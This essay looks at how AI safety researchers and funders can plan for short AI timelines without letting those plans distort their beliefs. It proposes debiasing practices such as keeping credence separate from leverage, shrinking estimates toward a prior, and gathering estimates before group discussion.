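Governments sometimes adopt a policy of acting as if a scenario were true. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind describes a briefing in November 2001 about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden. According to Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance they were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to "treat it as a certainty in terms of our response."

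Cheney's last five words make this an acceptance rather than a belief. But it isn't a leverage argument, because it ignores the harm the response would do in the other 99% of cases. Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people, and a response would prevent it but kill 5,000. If the threat were certain, the response would save a net 95,000 lives. At a 1% probability, it would save an expected 1,000 lives and kill 5,000 people. The response is worth carrying out only if the threat's probability is above 5%.

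The doctrine also removes the reason to find out how likely a threat is. When planners give a threat a decision weight, it matters whether their credence is 1% or 30%. If anything above 1% triggers the full response, revising the estimate from 2% to 30% doesn't change what they do. People tend to stop updating estimates they don't need, and then they have no belief left to keep separate from the plan.

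In August 2002, Cheney told an audience of veterans that there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. This is only weak evidence that treating a 1% threat as certain led him to believe in it. American intelligence agencies also wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so Cheney could have been certain even without the doctrine.

AI safety teams adopt a mild version of the doctrine when a manager tells everyone to assume that two years remain. That assumption can be sensible for choosing this year's experiments, but it becomes harmful when the team also uses it to decide whether to sign a ten-year lease or what to tell a government about when AI will arrive.

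### The case for planning vividly

People who write detailed scenarios reply that vivid planning improves their beliefs. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that describing a whole future step by step reveals questions and connections they would otherwise miss, and sometimes shows that a possibility is more or less likely than they thought. They compare it to the US military's war games about Taiwan. They wrote their scenario one period at a time, threw it away and wrote it again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a scenario, and on comments from over 100 people.

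A specific scenario can also be checked against events and corrected more precisely than a claim that AI is coming "soon." In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures of AI progress had moved at about 65% of the speed in the scenario, which they later raised to about 75% with more data. Kokotajlo then estimated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

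The clock is also less useful if events leave the scenario's path, because it measures how fast they move along it. By August, the scenario's prediction that China would consolidate its AI projects had not come true, and the group's largest quantitative miss was on how much attention the public paid to AI. The pace can change suddenly too. In November, the group calculated that METR's estimates implied an AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario, less than three months after finding that overall progress was behind it.

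Lifland and colleagues admitted in August that they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views when they chose numbers for their model. They tried to choose them without looking at the results, although Lifland had already seen the output of a simplified version. Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of setting the model independently gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because he guessed the inputs for all three. For one important input, though, the evidence he cited pointed to 3.5 months and he chose 5, partly out of deference to colleagues. That made his forecast later, so any bias from his own scenario was too small to see there.

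Growing confidence in short timelines has also mostly matched events. If planning for early AI had badly inflated expectations across the field, its forecasts should have overestimated progress. When Todd scored the forecasts, he found that AI experts had underestimated it, though by less than superforecasters had (people with outstanding records of predicting geopolitical events).

### Telling drift from evidence

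Good thinking about a scenario should be able to lower a person's credence in it as well as raise it. Someone who gives the early scenario 25% and expects a month of planning to bring them to 35% is already making a mistake. They should raise their credence now if they think the month will reveal real evidence, and otherwise ignore the rise when it comes. A month that has an even chance of taking them to 35% should have an even chance of taking them to 15%. When Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their timelines earlier in their April update, they began by reminding readers that they had promised to update in both directions, and their record since 2025 shows that they have.

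If a change in belief comes from evidence, that evidence should also persuade people who aren't planning for the scenario. METR's November report meets this standard fairly well. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose median for AI that learns on the job like a human had been 2032, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz. But the people who changed their minds tend to read each other's work and talk to each other, and Mowshowitz also found many who remained skeptical.

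A forecaster's credence should change only as much as the evidence supports. Suppose a forecaster gave a fast scenario a 20% chance, and a speed-up like the one METR reported had a 40% chance of appearing by November in that scenario and a 4% chance otherwise. Seeing the speed-up should raise the forecaster's credence to about 71%. But METR's estimate is uncertain, so the evidence is weaker than that. If the speed-up was only three times as likely to be reported in the fast scenario as otherwise, the credence should rise to about 43%. A forecaster who goes from 20% to 90% has updated more than the report justifies.

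The timing is harder to interpret. Mowshowitz asks why people needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress for months. Forecasters who had heard those statements and ignored them should explain what METR's report added. One reasonable answer is that the companies have an interest in making their progress sound fast and METR doesn't. Another possibility is that the report made it socially acceptable to say what people already believed. Planning didn't cause the change in either case.

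Mowshowitz warns that some people have gone beyond the evidence and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. Someone can follow both parts of this advice while putting the chance of superintelligence in 2027 below 50%, as he does.

A bet can show the difference between what a person accepts and what they believe, as it did for Bratman's builder. Money may be worth little after transformative AI arrives, so it is better to bet on an earlier milestone, such as the Automated Coder. A researcher who gives that milestone a 25% chance by some date should refuse to bet on it at even odds and accept at anything better than 3 to 1. If they later think even odds are fair but can't name anything new they have learned about AI, their plan has probably changed their belief.

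## Practices that correct the distortions

A bet can show that someone's beliefs have drifted, but by then they may have spent years planning on the wrong figure. Guarding against this error and the others while making the plan wastes less time, and most of the practices that help take an afternoon or less. All the evidence for these practices comes from outside AI safety. Experiments on other kinds of judgment support some of them, and others rest only on arithmetic.

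### Record two numbers, not one

A funder deciding on its next grant might consider three scenarios, in which transformative AI arrives early, late or in between. It might give each one a credence and a leverage score, defined here as how much good the first unit of work on that scenario would do if the scenario came true. Later units may do less.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
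| Leverage score | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Credence × leverage | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Share of the decision weight | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| Units all funders have already spent | 90 | 20 | 10 |

The staff should record the credences and the decision weights separately, with a date. Readers can then see that the early scenario has 53% of the weight in the funder's plans even though the funder still thinks there is a 70% chance of AI arriving later. This guards against belief drift and counting leverage twice.

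The credence is the only part of a leverage argument that can be checked against events, because it is the only forecast. Axt and To's (2024) review of ways to reduce bias, *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, attributes weather forecasters' accuracy about rain partly to constant, unambiguous feedback. That skill doesn't necessarily transfer, since forecasters in another study were more overconfident than students on general knowledge. A funder that wants feedback before transformative AI arrives should also record credences for nearer milestones. However, accuracy on those doesn't guarantee accuracy on later ones.

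In a reply to Ord's Forethought essay, Greenblatt explained that the probabilities he usually states are close to what he would believe without deferring to other experts. His full view, after deferring, is a bit wider and has a later median. Sharing the first view helps prevent cascades because listeners get his own judgment, not one already adjusted toward other people's. He should still base his plans on the full view.

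Other commenters on the essay discussed how to present AI timelines to the public. One suggested giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, much as American colleges report admission test scores. Another thought three numbers would confuse more than 90% of the people he knew. Ord suggested a sentence that states credence and leaves out leverage, saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040.

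Recording the numbers costs a few minutes. Whether it prevents belief drift is untested.

### Count what other people are doing

The early scenario has the highest score when credence is multiplied by leverage, but other funders have already spent 90 units there, so the next unit probably does less good than the score suggests. If every doubling of spending does the same amount of good, the value of one more unit is roughly the decision weight divided by existing spending. That value is 0.020 for the early scenario, 0.050 for the middle one and 0.060 for the late one, so the grant should go to the late scenario.

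The score has to leave out neglectedness for this to work, or dividing by spending will count the same fact twice.

Planned spending also matters. If another funder is about to put two units into the late scenario, that scenario's value falls to 0.6/12 = 0.050, the same as the middle scenario's. Calling that funder could therefore improve the decision more than another week of refining the scores.

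The main difficulty is finding out what everyone is doing, since no breakdown of AI safety work by scenario exists. A funder could begin by asking its own grantees which dates their work is for. The case for this practice rests on models of how researchers divide their labor, which nobody has checked against AI safety. It also depends on how quickly returns diminish. The middle scenario comes first if doubling the spending on a scenario multiplies its value by 1.41, but the early one comes first if returns don't diminish at all.

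### Pull the scores toward a prior

The early scenario's score of 6 is the highest of three rough guesses, so it is probably too high, and the middle scenario's 2, the lowest, is probably too low. Suppose the staff think 3 is typical of the scenarios they have assessed, and that the errors in their scores are about as large as the real differences between scenarios. They should then move each score halfway to 3, which gives 4.5 for the early scenario, 2.5 for the middle one and 3 for the third.

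| Method | Early | Middle | Late | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence × leverage | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Early |
| Divided by existing spending | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.060 | Late |
| Scores also moved halfway to 3 | 0.015 | 0.0625 | 0.060 | Middle |

Each correction has changed the answer, but some of the conclusions are more certain than others. The middle scenario beats the late one only if the staff give their own scores less than 60% of the weight and the prior the rest. The early scenario comes last at any weighting, and its score would have to be 18 instead of 6 to tie with the late one. If returns diminish about as fast as assumed, the funder can be fairly sure that the next grant should go to one of the other scenarios.

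The choice between the middle and late scenarios matters less than it appears from the table, because the funder can fund both. With ten units to give, it should divide them five and five under the original scores, and seven and three under the revised scores.

The method is not biased against early scenarios. If funders had spent 20 units on the early scenario instead of 90, it would rank first under all three methods.

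The best evidence for pulling estimates toward a prior is mathematical. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 programs. Half were poorly understood, with errors in their estimates four times as large as the others', though the two groups were equally good on average. An evaluator who trusted the highest estimate chose a poorly understood program 93% of the time, and that was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the poorly understood programs saved nearly twice as many lives, and adjusting every estimate toward a prior saved even more.

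Unlike in the simulation, a funder doesn't know how large the errors are or how much the programs really differ. The funder's errors may also be correlated, which would make the standard adjustment too strong. The staff may already have discounted a score, and discounting it again for the same weakness would be a mistake.

GiveWell doesn't formally correct for the optimizer's curse, partly because of such difficulties. Instead, it scrutinizes its top charities closely and discounts particular results it doubts. According to titotal, it multiplies the income gains in a study of deworming by 0.13 because nearly all the evidence comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. An AI safety funder could copy this by asking how much of a leverage score rests on one argument or one person's opinion.

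### List the assumptions and multiply them

When the funder chooses actual projects, each one adds its own assumptions. Suppose a proposal for the middle scenario would work only if a government agency adopted it, which has a 40% chance. The proposal's value falls from 0.0625 to 0.025, well below the late scenario's 0.060. But if the best late-scenario proposal also depends on an event with a 40% chance, its value falls to 0.024, and the two are about equal again.

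To estimate an option's chance of success, staff list everything that has to go right, estimate the probability of each item given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. They do the same for the main alternative, because listing the requirements for only one option makes that option look worse. Then they estimate the overall probability directly, without the list. If the two answers differ by a factor of three or more, either the list leaves out some routes to success or the direct estimate leaves out some obstacles.

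The 2015 paper *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* reports that many studies have found benefits from breaking a decision into parts, which gives some support for listing the assumptions behind a leverage argument. An hour is usually enough for a list of four or five. A longer list is more likely to multiply hedged guesses than to reveal anything, and forecasts like the 0.4% for transformative AI by 2043 illustrate this risk.

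### Score the plan in every scenario

A reader of Delaney's post on timelines proposed a grid with actions as rows, time periods as columns, and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell, even if only high, medium or low. The grid would make it easy to spot actions that do well in every period, which suit people who are very unsure when AI will arrive. It also reveals neglect of likely scenarios, as long as it has an entry for harm.

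The small version below uses the funder's credences and invented ratings, with each rating scored as 9 points for high, 3 for medium, 1 for low and −3 for harm.

| Grant | Early (0.3) | Middle (0.5) | Late (0.2) | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public warnings that name a date | High | Harm | Harm | 0.6 |
| Emergency plans for governments | High | Low | Low | 3.4 |
| Training people to test AI models | Medium | Medium | Medium | 3.0 |

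The warnings and the emergency plans look equally good to someone who fills in only the early column, but the full grid shows a clear difference between them. The grid doesn't settle whether emergency plans rank above training, because training comes first if "high" is worth 6 points instead of 9. The staff would need to agree on what "high" means before they could rank those two.

People with long-timelines projects need the early column just as much. A commenter on Ord's essay reported seeing almost no research on how to solve AI's non-alignment problems if timelines are short.

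The people proposing a plan are badly placed to identify its harms, so somebody else should do it. The proposers could also hold a "premortem", in which they imagine that the project has failed miserably a year from now and explain why. *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* (2015) found no published evidence that this popular technique works. It also found none for safety margins, such as multiplying an engineer's estimate of the concrete a dam needs by 3 or even 8. A fixed margin has the same fault as the blanket discounts that Karnofsky objected to.

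### Swap the skills

An interpretability researcher who concludes that interpretability will be decisive can ask whether they would accept an equally good argument for monitoring, which someone else does better. To test this properly, they should write the argument down, replace interpretability with monitoring, and mark each step they would now question. If they would want a second experiment before believing the monitoring version, they need one for interpretability too.

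The test is for motivated reasoning about what matters to the field, and it doesn't stop anyone from choosing work they are good at.

People tend to rate a study more highly when it supports what they already believe. Axt and To describe an experiment in which a similar test weakened this bias. It asked people whether they would have thought as well of the study if it had reached the opposite conclusion. People also estimate completion times more realistically for other people's projects than for their own. Neither result is about leverage, but both suggest that changing who benefits, or who is doing the work, changes how carefully people think.

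The test takes little effort, but it is easy to pass dishonestly, because a researcher can always find some difference between the two arguments and decide that it justifies treating them differently. A colleague from the other specialty will be harder to convince.

### Consider the opposite

The skills test is one example of a wider method, deliberately looking for reasons a judgment might be wrong. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this method in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they check their impressions of someone's personality. In both, getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

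*Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler and Strack, 2000) reports a later test of this method on experts. An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 car mechanics and dealers and asked what it was worth. He told some that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 German marks, and others about 5,000. Such a number, called an anchor, tends to pull people's estimates toward it, even when it is obviously arbitrary. The pull was weaker on the experts who first had to list reasons why the experimenter's figure might be wrong. In earlier research, neither a prize for accuracy nor a warning about the bias had helped.

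Many people in AI safety probably have an anchor of this kind. Someone who has heard that work on short timelines has three times the leverage will tend to estimate a figure near 3 for their own work. The evidence about warnings suggests that telling them the 3 came from a survey about something slightly different won't help much. Before making an estimate, they should write down several reasons why the multiplier might be 1 for them.

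The alternative has to be plausible. In one experiment that Axt and To review, explaining a second possible result made people's judgments more accurate, but a follow-up suggested that this happens only when the second possibility is plausible. A researcher who expects transformative AI in 2028 will learn little from imagining that it arrives in 2090, and more from imagining that it arrives in 2034.

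A researcher working alone can also imagine the estimate of someone who disagrees with them and average it with their own. People who did this with their first guess were more accurate than people who imagined someone who agreed. If the researcher's multiplier is 3 and a reasonable skeptic would say 1, the average on a log scale is about 1.7.

The effects are sometimes small. In a 2024 experiment on choosing suppliers, *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, considering the opposite lowered some inflated ratings by about 0.3 standard deviations and left others unchanged. There is also little evidence that training lasts. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) found only 12 studies that measured an intervention's effects at least two weeks later, and only one of those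 tested whether people used what they had learned in a different setting. They concluded that there isn't enough evidence that such interventions substantially improve real decisions. So it would be better to put the question on the grant form, where people have to answer it every time, than to run a workshop on bias.

The method may also make people more moderate without making them more accurate. By one account, thinking of alternatives makes people feel less certain, so they drift toward the middle of the scale. That helps overconfident people, but it would have hurt most of the AI forecasters Todd scored, who were already underestimating progress. To guard against this, people can also consider the opposite of a moderate view.

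### Estimate first, talk later

The average of ten people's estimates is much more accurate than a single estimate if their errors are independent. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, the average is only about as accurate as that of two independent people. Much of the shared error comes from people talking to each other, so a group should collect estimates before discussing them. This targets herding and also limits belief drift that spreads between colleagues.

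First, each person privately writes down credences and leverage scores with a one-sentence explanation. Someone collects them and shows everyone the full spread without names. The group discusses the largest disagreements. Then each person revises in private, and the group keeps both the original and revised answers.

Keeping the first set of estimates matters because discussion can produce agreement without accuracy. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015) explains that people who learn one another's estimates usually move toward the common values. If the group was already biased, its members cluster more tightly around the wrong answer, which looks like a consensus. In *Diversity of opinions promotes herding in uncertain crowds* (2022), people guessed the prices of unfamiliar paintings, discussed some of them in groups of five, and then guessed again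 in private. Groups that began with more varied opinions herded more. AI safety researchers estimating leverage also have varied opinions and little certainty.

Discussion can also make estimates more accurate. *Adolescents show collective intelligence which can be driven by a geometric mean* (2018) reports an experiment in which 96 of 147 participants gave a more accurate estimate when they agreed on one with their group than they first had alone. When they answered individually again afterward, only 76 of the 147, barely more than half, did better than at first. If that applies to funders, the figure they agree on in a meeting is more useful than the opinions they hold individually afterward.

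Whether social influence helps depends on how a group communicates and where its members start, according to *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, which reanalyzed data on 2,885 people. It also depends on the question. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* (2022) describes research in which one person with the right answer can persuade a mistaken majority if they can demonstrate that it is right. Someone reviewing a leverage estimate can demonstrate that a colleague has multiplied by leverage twice, or that another funder already pays for the work, but cannot demonstrate today that transformative AI will arrive in 2029. A group should therefore discuss arithmetic, evidence and who is doing what, and collect members' forecasts privately.

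Having people write down their answers separately before they see any shared arguments takes perhaps an extra day. The Centre for Effective Altruism could have avoided much of the dispute about its summit survey by collecting everyone's answers before sending out the memos. But people who have read the same arguments for years don't have independent views even when they answer separately, so a funder should also ask a few people from outside its usual circle.

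### Specialize, and check the whole field

If every researcher divided their time among scenarios, they would waste a lot of it learning the basics of each one. Suppose it takes a year to learn enough to be useful in any one scenario. Three researchers who each spend three years on a different scenario would produce six years of useful work in total. If each instead spent one year on each of the three scenarios, they would produce none.

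A person can therefore work only on early-arrival scenarios while thinking them 30% likely. The field needs to cover the range of possible dates, and in his Forethought essay Ord says that funders, career advisers and movement builders should think about the overall portfolio. He also warns against treating uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date is most convenient.

As a rough check, the funder in the example can compare actual spending with what the adjusted scores imply. Under the same assumption about returns, the early, middle and late scenarios should have about 42%, 39% and 19% of all spending, but they have 75%, 17% and 8%. New money can correct the imbalance, so nobody working on early arrival has to move. On the adjusted scores, the early scenario wouldn't need another unit until the other two had received about 93 more.

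Specialists need to know about the other scenarios so they can avoid making them worse and notice when they should switch. Most of the extra work falls to whoever keeps the count. Models of scientific communities support this division of labor, but no one has compared an AI safety field that follows it with one that doesn't.

### Three objections

Most of these practices would delay urgent work only slightly, even if transformative AI may be two years away. A researcher who spent a month on estimates would lose 4% of that time, but a day is only about 0.2% of two working years. A day of checking is therefore worthwhile if it has a 1 in 20 chance of moving the researcher to a project that is 5% better. A six-month campaign has time for less checking, and a team responding to an incident has time for almost none. Karnofsky argues in a post for GiveWell that people most need to check their reasoning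 when one option looks far better than the rest on thin evidence, which is when a leverage argument makes checking look like a waste of time.

The scores may also be falsely precise. The funder's middle scenario beat the late one by 0.0625 to 0.060, a difference that means nothing when the scores are guesses. Small choices about method can also matter a lot. Karnofsky believed that the beer-rating site he used as an example had once relied on a stronger prior, and that its rankings changed dramatically when the site weakened that prior. In GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, he argues for being more hesitant to act on an estimate when the reasoning behind it is shaky, even if the estimate has already been adjusted.

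This is a good reason not to let tiny differences in the estimates decide a grant, but it doesn't justify going back to intuition, which involves the same guesses without showing them. As titotal observes, replacing a calculation with a gut feeling only adds another way for the ranking to be wrong. The funder should vary the numbers and see which conclusions hold. Here, the early scenario ranks low under nearly every variation except returns that barely diminish, while the order of the other two changes easily.

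The most serious objection is that every correction involves a choice, so people can use one to defend the project they already wanted. An advocate of the late scenario can insist that the staff's scores deserve 70% of the weight, and an advocate of the middle scenario can say 40%. An advocate of the early scenario can argue that AI safety is too small for returns to have started diminishing. All three positions are respectable, and each makes its advocate's scenario rank first.

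The staff can reduce distortion by fixing the prior, its weight and their assumption about returns before anyone proposes a scenario. Axt and To report that committing to criteria beforehand eliminated gender bias in one hiring experiment. They also report that people who expected to justify how they reached a financial decision searched for information more thoroughly and made better judgments. Neither measure will stop someone from biasing the result if they can guess what a rule will produce.

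A correction for overestimation should also apply to both sides of a comparison. Suppose a book would take five years to write and do ten times as much good as quick work, but there is an even chance that AI arrives before it is finished, in which case the book does no good and quick work does three times as much as it otherwise would. The book needs to be four times as good as quick work, so its tenfold advantage is easily enough. A supporter of quick work could invoke the optimizer's curse and move that advantage halfway to 1 on a log scale, which makes it about 3.2 and puts quick work ahead. But the threefold advantage is also a rough estimate, and moving it halfway to 1 makes it about 1.7. The book then needs an advantage of only about 2.7, so it comes out ahead again.
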